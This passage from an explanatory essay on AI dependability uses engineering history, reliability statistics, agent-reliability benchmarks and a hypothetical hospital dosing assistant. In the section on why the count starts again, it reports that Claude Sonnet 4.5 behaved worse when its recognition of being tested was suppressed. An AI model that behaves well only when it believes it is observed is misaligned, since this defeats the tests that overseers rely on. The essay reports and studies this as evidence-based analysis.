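The work did require some physics. Without the scaling rule, the tables would have applied only to the three-foot pine models. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, Durand and Lesley checked the rule by comparing their wind-tunnel results with tests of five full-sized propellers on an aeroplane. The tables also helped other researchers develop the theory. A later government study, *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, used the measurements to look for the mechanism by which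 a propeller acts on the air.

### Training sweeps

AI developers do something similar when they run a sweep. They choose several values for settings such as the learning rate and batch size, train a small model with each combination, and compare the losses. They then use the best settings, or a trend in the results, to plan a larger model. Hyperparameter transfer serves much the same purpose as Durand's scaling rule. However, testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten settings with two values each would require 1,024 training runs.

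The two differ in whether they measure what people relying on the results need to know. Durand measured thrust and torque, which an aircraft designer needs, but a sweep usually measures average loss, which is not what a hospital needs to know.

Operating conditions are also much harder to describe for an AI model. For a propeller of a given shape, Durand could reduce them largely to one number, and performance changed smoothly with that number, so a designer could estimate performance between two tests. Nobody has found a short list of numbers that captures everything a patient's record might contain. Two patients whose records differ by a single word, such as "allergic" and "not allergic", may need completely different drugs.

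A propeller that Durand had tested would also give nearly the same thrust a week later. In a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, Charles Isbell, Michael Littman and Peter Norvig point out that many machine-learning procedures include randomness, so two training runs may produce different results. A developer can learn a lot from a sweep about how to train the next model, but has to test that model separately to learn where it fails.

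### Steam engines and boilers

LeCun listed the steam engine among the devices that came before their theory. He said that attacking deep learning for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. Carnot was the French engineer whose 1824 analysis led to thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. LeCun was right about the order of events, since Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, more than a century before Carnot wrote. Vincenti also used the steam engine as an example when he told Invention & Technology that it is hard to find technologies whose theory was well worked out before the practice.

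The aeroplane, also on LeCun's list, fits less well. Vincenti's book compares the Wright brothers with French inventors who began experimenting at about the same time. The French mostly tried out their ideas in flight, while the Wrights used calculations and wind-tunnel tests to reject bad designs before flying them. The Wrights, who succeeded first, had no complete theory of flight, but their knowledge went beyond a list of tricks that worked.

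The steam engine's history also includes many deaths. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58. By then, thermodynamics had been an established science for about half a century.

Jackson credits thermodynamics with providing the scientific basis for eliminating explosions in the high-pressure engines of the early nineteenth century. The dates make it hard to accept this as the main explanation, and so does the way a boiler bursts. For a cylindrical boiler with thin walls, the pull that tends to split it lengthwise is

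stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

In a boiler with a radius of 600 mm, walls 12 mm thick and a pressure of 1 newton per square millimetre (about ten times atmospheric pressure), the stress in the walls is 50 newtons per square millimetre. If rust removes half the thickness of the walls, the stress doubles to 100, but the pressure gauge reads the same. Thermodynamics relates the pressure of steam to its temperature, but an engineer cannot use it to find how thick a rusty plate is or how much stress the metal can take.

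People reduced these dangers in more direct ways. Inspectors looked for corrosion, standards for materials set a minimum strength for the plates, and construction rules limited the pressure for a given wall and seam. The US Congress introduced inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838 and strengthened them in 1852. After the Brockton disaster, Massachusetts issued rules for building boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drew up a boiler code for wider use, with a first edition dated 1914. Explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century. It is difficult to say how much the code contributed, because manufacturers were also switching to better steel and safer designs.

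LeCun's side can reasonably conclude that engineers could build engines and start making them safer without waiting for thermodynamics. But a device can be useful for generations and still kill people, so its usefulness is poor evidence that anyone should depend on it. Rahimi and Recht can point out that engines became safer through knowledge based on careful measurement, though most of that knowledge was about how boilers fail. That is closer to the understanding of failures that Recht wants than to a general theory of why engines work.

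Boiler inspectors could measure the thickness of a boiler's wall and calculate how close it was to bursting. Nobody yet has a comparable measurement for a trained model.

### Normal and radical design

The boiler code was possible because most boilers had become alike. Vincenti called work on a familiar kind of device "normal design". The engineer knows from the start how the device works and what features it usually has, and has good reason to expect a device designed along those lines to work. Before the jet engine, for example, a designer of aircraft engines took for granted that the engine would burn petrol, have pistons and run on a four-stroke cycle, and tried to make it lighter, more powerful or more economical. In "radical design", the engineer doesn't know how to arrange the device, or perhaps even how it will work, and hopes only for something good enough to develop further.

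Jackson's example of radical design is Karl Benz's first car, which had three wheels. Benz probably gave it a single front wheel because he couldn't work out how to steer two, which have to turn by different angles on a bend. A builder of horse-drawn carriages had patented a solution about seventy years earlier, but Benz didn't know of it. He rediscovered the principle and used it in a four-wheeled car in 1893. Cars were an international industry by about 1905, but Jackson says normal design in cars began only in the 1920s.

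Normal design makes devices more dependable partly because engineers can learn specific lessons from failures. After wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, designers of suspension bridges learned to account for its effect on narrow, shallow roadways, and they still teach this to students. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, partly because of software faults. The investigators had standard names for the mechanical parts, such as the turntable and the flattener, but not for the parts of the software. Because such software had no normal design, they could recommend better testing and documentation but not specific changes to a standard layout. Jackson writes that similar errors contributed to further radiation accidents about 25 years later.

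It can also take a long time to state what users want. By about 1918, pilots were asking for aircraft that were stable, responsive and unsurprising. Researchers took more than twenty years to turn these wishes into properties that a designer could aim for, and their answers applied only to aircraft with the usual wing and tail. Developers who want an AI system to be "helpful" or "safe" have a similar problem, made harder because the systems keep changing.

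### Where AI development stands

Some parts of AI development have moved further towards normal design than others. Developers of language models now take much for granted, including the transformer network, gradient descent, and pre-training followed by post-training. They know that models built this way usually work, and they spend much of their effort on improving them, so their work resembles the design of piston engines. But they know much less about how the finished models work, and in that respect their work is still closer to radical design.

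The software work around models has also lagged behind ordinary programming. In a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, Isbell, Littman and Norvig described organisations in which researchers developed machine-learning programs without practices that programmers had used for decades, such as version control (which records every change to a program), unit tests (which automatically check its small parts), code reviews and written analyses of failures. They called this an avoidable source of failures. They wrote about "some organizations" and gave no figures, so the article does not show how common the problem was. It is also too old to show what leading companies do today.

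Better habits would solve only part of the problem. A programmer who fixes a small fault in conventional software can usually test only the affected parts. Isbell, Littman and Norvig noted, however, that when a developer retrains a model on new data, its behaviour may change in places with no obvious connection to that data. They also thought developers could put more effort into verifying one large model and then adapt it to many tasks. This would give engineers something like a standard component, with known properties and faults.

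A hospital that used a standard component would still have much to design. Isbell, Littman and Norvig reported that many programs for reading medical images had reached accuracies above 95% but that few were in use, because their developers had not convinced doctors that the results would hold with other X-ray machines and in other hospitals. The dosing assistant also requires choices about which databases the model can consult, what the pharmacist sees and when the software blocks a dose. If the assistant gave a patient an overdose, investigators could name the drug database and the confirmation screen, but they would probably have no name for the part of the network that had produced the dose.

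## What dependability means and how it is measured

Investigators of an overdose have an established vocabulary for failure, even though they may have no name for the part of the network that went wrong. A joint committee of computer engineers began work on this vocabulary in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". Service here means a system's behaviour as its users perceive it, so the hospital would look at the doses the system produces, not at what happens inside the model.

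The word "justifiably" matters because people can trust a system without good reason. Pharmacists may trust the assistant because it has been right all month, or because they have no time to check it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and note that people may accept it unthinkingly or even unwillingly. The less a hospital does to cope with the assistant's failures, the more it is trusting the assistant. Even if its managers believe otherwise, a hospital trusts its assistant a great deal if it sets no dose limits and its pharmacists confirm each proposal in two seconds.

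Every system fails sometimes, so the same paper gives a second definition that can serve as a test. A dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone must set those limits beforehand. For example, the hospital might accept five proposals a day that need a small correction, but only one seriously harmful dose in ten years. These figures are illustrative, and the second rate is far too low for ordinary testing to confirm.

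Dependability has five attributes. Availability means that the assistant is ready when a pharmacist needs it, and reliability means that it keeps giving correct service. Safety means that it has no catastrophic consequences for users or their surroundings. Integrity means that nothing improperly alters the system, for example by overwriting the drug database. Maintainability means that staff can repair and modify it. These attributes can conflict. If the hospital blocks every doubtful dose, the assistant becomes somewhat safer but somewhat less available.

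### From fault to failure

Engineers separate three things that people often confuse. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. (This "error" is different from the numerical error of earlier sections, which was the gap between a predicted dose and the right one.)

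The hospital's switch from kilograms to pounds shows how a fault leads to an error and an error to a failure. The fault is a mismatch between two pieces of software, and it enters the system when the new records program goes live. Nothing happens at first because the morning's patients all take fixed-dose drugs. Engineers call such a fault dormant. Then a pharmacist opens the record of the 20 kg child, who needs a drug dosed by body weight. The assistant now holds a weight of 44 kg, which is an error, and uses it to calculate a dose of 440 mg, which is a second error. The assistant fails when that dose appears on the pharmacist's screen.

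The hospital's system has not failed yet, because it includes the pharmacist. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system around it. If the pharmacist sees that the dose is too high for a small child and rejects it, the hospital's system does not fail. If the pharmacist confirms the dose and a nurse gives the drug, it does. People therefore have to agree on where the system ends before they argue about whether "the AI" failed.

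They also have to agree on what the system is for. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's intended function, and they accept that the written specification may describe that function badly. Suppose the hospital's specification covers the size of each dose but omits allergies. A correctly sized dose of penicillin for an allergic patient would meet the specification and still be a failure. People may recognise such failures only by their consequences, and may disagree about whether they are failures.

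Engineers can address this chain in four ways. They can prevent faults, tolerate the ones that remain, find and remove them, and forecast how many are left and what harm they could do. Prevention and tolerance enable a system to deliver good service, while removal and forecasting give people reason to be confident in it. Removing faults from a trained model is especially hard because there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining may introduce new faults.

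### Capability, accuracy, safety and trustworthiness

Developers usually report capability as a model's average success on a set of tasks, and accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Neither figure refers to a period of time. Reliability in the engineering sense does, since it is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Suppose that the assistant gets 99.9% of its doses right and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through a day of 1,000 doses without a mistake is

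0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

For a whole week, the chance is about 0.1%. An accuracy that sounds excellent for one dose can mean a mistake on most days.

Safety is only one attribute of dependability, and a system can have it while lacking the others. An assistant that never proposes a harmful dose but crashes every night is safe and unreliable. Avižienis and colleagues concluded that trustworthiness and dependability had essentially the same goals. AI researchers have since widened trustworthiness to include fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The hospital could have good reason to depend on an assistant whose reasoning nobody can follow, but many AI researchers would hesitate to call that assistant trustworthy.

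### What a reliability claim has to contain

A company that advertises its assistant as "99.9% reliable" tells a hospital very little. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), Pan, Hong and Xie, three reliability engineers, accept a reliability claim only if it defines failure, describes the operating conditions, and comes with evidence.

The hospital could define a failure as a proposed dose more than 10% away from the pharmacist's figure, a proposed drug the patient is allergic to, or an unauthorised change to a record. The operating conditions might be adults on six named wards, 40 listed drugs, weights in kilograms and the current version of the model. The evidence would be the year of comparisons on those wards and the regular checks since. Pan and colleagues insist that evidence applies to an exact configuration, so when someone changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow,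 the affected parts need testing again. Under this rule, the hospital would have retested the assistant before relying on records in pounds.

Their definition of failure includes how a system reaches its answer. Even if the assistant proposes the right dose, it has failed if it opened a patient's file without permission or chose the dose for an invalid reason. The second condition is hard to apply because a model's written reasoning may be a story made up after the fact. Pan and colleagues warn against treating a check of that reasoning as a guarantee.

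They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. This is sensible, but an assistant that passed all 1,000 cases to the pharmacist would never fail by this measure, so the hospital would also have to count unnecessary referrals.

Counts of failures in use also need a denominator, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues studied self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019, using records of disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles, because its cars had driven much further. Zoox had only 58 disengagements, but its rate was 0.593 per 1,000 miles.

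People can also easily see progress in the records that may not be there. The researchers could not distinguish the apparent fall in Waymo's rate, about 2% a month, from no change once they corrected for the variation in its monthly counts, which was about twice what the simplest statistical model allows. After the correction, they could still distinguish Cruise's improvement of about 7% a month and Pony AI's of about 14% from no change.

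A count of disengagements doesn't measure crashes, and it misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupted. The hospital would have the same problem if it counted the proposals that pharmacists reject. The count would miss every bad dose that a pharmacist confirmed, and it could fall either because the assistant had improved or because the pharmacists had stopped checking.

Researchers do not yet have comparable field records for AI agents, which are systems in which a model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Pan and colleagues call for a collection that would record each failure along with the amount of use, software versions and surrounding conditions. For now, most of the evidence comes from tests in artificial settings.

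### Two assistants with the same average

Developers often run each test task once and report the average, which can hide how consistently an assistant succeeds on the same task. Suppose Assistant A always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while Assistant B has a 0.8 probability of success on every attempt at any task. Each assistant attempts a randomly chosen task five times.

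| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of at least one success in five | 80% | 99.97% |
| Chance of five successes in five | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

B's chance of five successes is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. B looks better than A if one good result is enough, as it may be for a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep the one that works. It looks far worse if all five attempts must succeed.

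Rabanser and colleagues use the score in the last row. If p is the probability of success on a task, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task on which an assistant always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. Each of B's tasks contributes (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. Researchers never know the true success rate p, so they estimate it from a few runs. With five runs per task, B would score about 0.49 on average, because results from small samples tend to be more one-sided than the true rate. A five-run score therefore somewhat overstates the consistency of an inconsistent system.

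The hospital would probably prefer A if it could tell which tasks A fails. If A failed only on doses for newborn babies, pharmacists could work those out themselves and use the assistant for everyone else. But consistency is not good in itself, since an assistant that always fails also scores 1. A pharmacist who asks A again gets the same wrong dose, while B might give a different answer the second time, which would be a warning. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if engineers can reliably trigger it and "elusive" if they cannot. Solid faults are easier to track down.

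### Twelve measures of fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues, of Princeton University, released their paper in February 2026 and later revised it for a machine-learning conference. The first version covered 14 models and found that reliability had improved only modestly over nearly two years of rapid progress, according to *New Paper*, a post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers chose four dimensions of reliability, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries, and split them into twelve measures.

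| Dimension | What the researchers measure | What a hospital would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Does the same record lead to the same dose each time? |
| Robustness | Effects of tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Does the dose change if a pharmacist words the request differently? |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Does the stated confidence show which doses to check? |
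| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | How often does the assistant break a rule, and how much harm could follow? |

The Princeton team used two existing sets of tasks. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent acts as a customer-service worker who can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team kept only the other 26.

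Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's computers. The researchers also reworded each request five times, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was and had a language model judge whether it had broken any rules.

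Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Consistency was the weakest point. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The top-ranked agent on Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page solved 34.7% of the tasks and scored 0.72 for consistency, while the sixth-ranked agent solved 74.7% and scored 0.63. A weak agent can earn a good consistency score by failing the same tasks every time.

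The robustness results were better, though uneven. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. They had more trouble when requests were reworded without changing the meaning, and the latest models showed only modest improvement. This would be a concern in a hospital, where pharmacists may phrase the same request differently.

The researchers separate two skills under predictability, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An assistant that gets 70% of cases right and claims 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a pharmacist decide which doses to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination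 has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The Brier score combines both skills. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The assistant that always claims 70% would score 0.79, so a score can be high even when an agent's confidence doesn't help tell its successes from its failures.

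Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, gives an accuracy of 79.5% and a predictability of 0.84 on one of the two sets of tasks. An agent with the same accuracy would also score about 0.84 if it claimed 79.5% confidence every time. On the other set, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and a predictability of 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 that an equally accurate agent would score by always claiming 62.8% confidence. Its consistency was 0.84 on the first set and 0.61 on the second.

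Safety improved the most clearly. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. This is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to calculate doses, although reliability depends heavily on the type of task, according to Princeton's *Key Findings* page.

The researchers calculate the safety score as

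safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

They count a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They keep safety out of the overall average because an agent could behave well 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. The worst possible act counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas Avižienis and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for harm that is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service. A hospital would need to look at each severe violation separately.

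Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They tested agents on two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and ran each set with only one design of surrounding software. The language model that judged safety may be unreliable, and other experts might choose different measures. The researchers also turned off randomness, which may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The team's results site, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers 15 agents, so the findings may not hold for models released since mid-2026.

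They also concede that their scores do not measure reliability in the engineering sense, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for a general-purpose agent or what conditions it will face. Pan and colleagues ask for both to be specified. The hospital can specify these more easily than the developer of a general agent can, because it can list its own drugs, wards and unacceptable outcomes.

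### Whether capability brings reliability with it

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports time horizons that show the gap between occasional and regular success. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, and is shorter because models do better on shorter tasks.

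Suppose, for illustration, that a model's odds of success double whenever the task is half as long, and that its 50% horizon is two hours. Its odds are even at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at 30 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. For 99% success, the odds have to be 99 to 1, and the task can last little more than a minute. Someone who hears that a model can do two-hour tasks may badly overestimate the work they can safely leave to it. Even an 80% horizon is an average over many tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the model behaves like assistant A or assistant B.

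Imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. Reliability might still follow if capability keeps rising, and Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably stay so because researchers keep designing harder tests.

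The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so a large enough gain in accuracy must also raise consistency. Researchers' tests get harder every year, but a hospital's task may stay much the same. If that task is also fairly narrow, better models may well provide most of the consistency the hospital wants.

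They would not necessarily provide the other things it needs. At 99% accuracy, the assistant still proposes ten wrong doses a day, and nobody can tell from its accuracy or consistency whether one of them is a tenfold overdose that it proposes with complete confidence.

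## Whether a system can be dependable without being understood

The hospital can find out from its records how often the assistant has been right, but it has to decide whether to rely on it for patients who have not arrived yet. Rahimi took it for granted that such reliance needs rigorous knowledge. The argument behind his assumption runs roughly as follows:

1. People can justifiably rely on a system only if they have grounds to expect good behaviour in cases that nobody has tested.
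2. Tests cover only the conditions under which someone ran them.
3. Only knowledge of how the system works reaches beyond those conditions.
4. So nobody can justifiably rely on a system without understanding it.

People rely on a system in untested cases, because every new patient is one. But no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, so people have to choose which untested cases a claim of dependability covers. If the hospital limits its claim to adults on its six wards and to 40 drugs, it needs grounds for expecting good doses in those cases only, and can leave the rest to the pharmacists.

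### How far a clean record reaches

The claim that tests cover only tested conditions could refer to individual cases or to kinds of case. Suppose the hospital has checked a random sample of doses for adults on the six wards. It can still draw conclusions about the dose for an adult who arrives there tomorrow, much as a pollster can about voters nobody interviewed. But it can learn nothing from that sample about the dose for a premature baby, who is a different kind of patient.

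Even for familiar cases, a sample supports only a limited claim. Let p be the probability that a proposal is dangerous. If the proposals are independent of one another, the chance of n proposals in a row without a dangerous one is

(1 − p)^n

The hospital wants to know how large p could be after a clean run of that length. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

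(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which means that if the true rate were higher, a run with this few failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the assistant has a 95% chance of being safe.

| Claim the hospital wants to make | Proposals needed without a dangerous one | Time at 1,000 a day |
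|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 dangerous proposal in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |

A rate of 1 in 100,000 still allows a dangerous proposal every 100 days. If the hospital would accept only one in ten years, it would need to observe about 30 years without one. If one dangerous proposal does occur, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and establishing the 1 in 100,000 rate takes roughly 470 days instead of 300.

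The main obstacle is deciding whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this often makes a test slower than real use. At ten proposals a second, the assistant could work through 300,000 old patient records in little more than eight hours. But if a pharmacist needed two minutes to check each dose, the checking would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

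Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, were mainly concerned with systems that act many times a second. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and more than a million years for a flight-control computer that receives ten inputs a second.

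The requirement most often quoted for critical systems in civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain the need for such a strict target in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To show by testing alone that a system meets the target, engineers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years, without a failure.

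Running many copies at once shortens the wait. Butler and Finelli found that testing to their own, stricter target would still take 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they doubted that anyone would often pay to test more than ten. AI developers can test more copies because each costs very little. A hundred hospitals using the same version could collect 300,000 proposals in three days. However, they could pool their results only if their patients, drugs and software were much alike. If they ran the trial in live use without independent checks, they might discover a fault by injuring someone.

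Testing is still useful for more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends this kind of testing but warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Testing to the hospital's target of 1 in 100,000 is expensive but feasible.

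### Confidence from outside the test

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to treat the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a system run for a time T without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

T ÷ (T + t)

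After 300 days without a failure, the chance of another 300 is one half, and the chance of another ten years is about 8%. Any confidence much beyond that has to come from what the observer believed before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million hours essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

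This result is the best support for the necessity argument, because understanding the design is an obvious source of well-founded prior belief. But engineers have other sources. They trust a new product more if it differs little from a proven one, has a simple design, or comes from makers who have succeeded before.

A good history is worth less than people tend to think. Suppose that every project a company undertakes has the same chance of success, and that we start out knowing nothing about that chance. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is

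(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If a company's last five models all proved dependable, the chance that the next one will be too is six in seven. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the projects are alike, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A hospital would have the same difficulty comparing two language models.

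### Why the count starts again

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trial. But developers want to correct any fault they find, and a correction can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. To be confident that a correction did no damage, engineers have to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

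Correcting faults also brings less and less improvement. In data that the two researchers took from tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that often cause errors show up early, so the remaining faults rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

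Suppose the company behind the assistant replaces the model every 60 days. Each version then makes 60,000 proposals at the hospital, and even a perfect record can only support the claim that at most 1 in 20,000 proposals is a dangerous dose. To combine the old and new versions' records, the hospital would need a reason, beyond the counts themselves, to believe that the differences between the versions don't affect how often they propose dangerous doses.

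A change in the patients can do as much damage as a change in the model. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, calculate a network's failure rate over its operational profile, meaning the possible inputs and how likely each one is. If the assistant makes a dangerous proposal for 1 adult in 100,000 but for 1 infant in 1,000, and one patient in 1,000 is an infant, the overall rate is about 1 in 91,000. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and infants become a fifth of its patients, the rate rises to about 1 in 4,800, nineteen times as high, even though the model hasn't changed.

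Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. A structural engineer can test a beam under a heavier load than it will carry in use, and then expect it to hold ordinary loads. They thought software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some quantity gets too large.

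Language models pose a further problem because the test can itself be an unusual condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. If a model behaves well only in situations that look like tests, increasing the number of trials from 300,000 to 300 million would not correct the misleading result. The hospital's comparisons are less prone to this problem because its pharmacists make them on real patients during ordinary work.

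### Treatments that nobody could explain

Medicine is the usual counterexample to the claim that we must understand a system's mechanism to predict how it will behave beyond the cases we tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise patients' moods although its mechanism is uncertain. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or an alternative. If the treated group does better, they have good evidence that the treatment caused the difference, even if nobody can explain how.

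Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible mechanism too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people were developing more cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that a hospital should ask for evidence of accuracy before an explanation, and should use each program only for the task it was tested on.

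Restricting a system to the tasks it was tested on is harder than it sounds. A program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as lower risk. This matched the records, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had lowered their death rate. But a doctor who used the program to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Defenders of opaque programs can fairly reply that nobody had tested it for that decision. But to recognize that this was a different task from predicting deaths, someone had to know how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma and see that the program associated asthma with low risk.

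The comparison with drugs is weaker in other ways too. A trial fixes the dose and defines the population, and patients next year will take the same molecule that was tested. A language model may change with each software release. The hospital could insist on keeping one version, but the hospital's drug database and records software would still change. A drug also has a short list of approved uses, whereas people can ask a language model for almost anything.

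Medical evidence is also imperfect, because patients often differ from the people in the trials. Doctors have to judge how age or a second illness will alter a drug's effect, and they do so partly by intuition, which is no easier to inspect than a neural network. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. The dosing assistant is a tool when pharmacists actually check its proposals, but it comes close to acting on its own when they confirm each one in two seconds.

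### Reliability as a ground for trust

Philosophers have asked the same question about computer simulations, which scientists use to forecast the weather or model the climate. A simulation may involve so many steps that no person could check them all. Paul Humphreys called such a process epistemically opaque. Nobody would be justified in believing its results if justification required someone to follow every step.

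In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reject that requirement. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, which we couldn't say if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck.

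Durán and Formanek require people to show that the process is reliable, which Goldman did not, and they list four sources of evidence. One is verification and validation, which means checking that a program correctly solves the equations it was written to solve and that its results match measurements of the real world. Another is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. The other two are a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself.

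Durán later extended this account from simulations to algorithms in general. Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medicine, in a paper that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. Durán and Jongsma argue that some insight into how an algorithm works can help build trust but is not a sufficient reason to trust the algorithm.

Verification provides weaker support for the dosing assistant than for a climate simulation. Scientists who write a climate simulation know which equations it should solve, so they can check the program against them. Engineers can check that the dosing assistant's code carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but nobody has written down what the network as a whole is supposed to calculate. The hospital therefore has to rely more on comparisons with pharmacists and on past performance, the evidence that a change in conditions is most likely to undermine.

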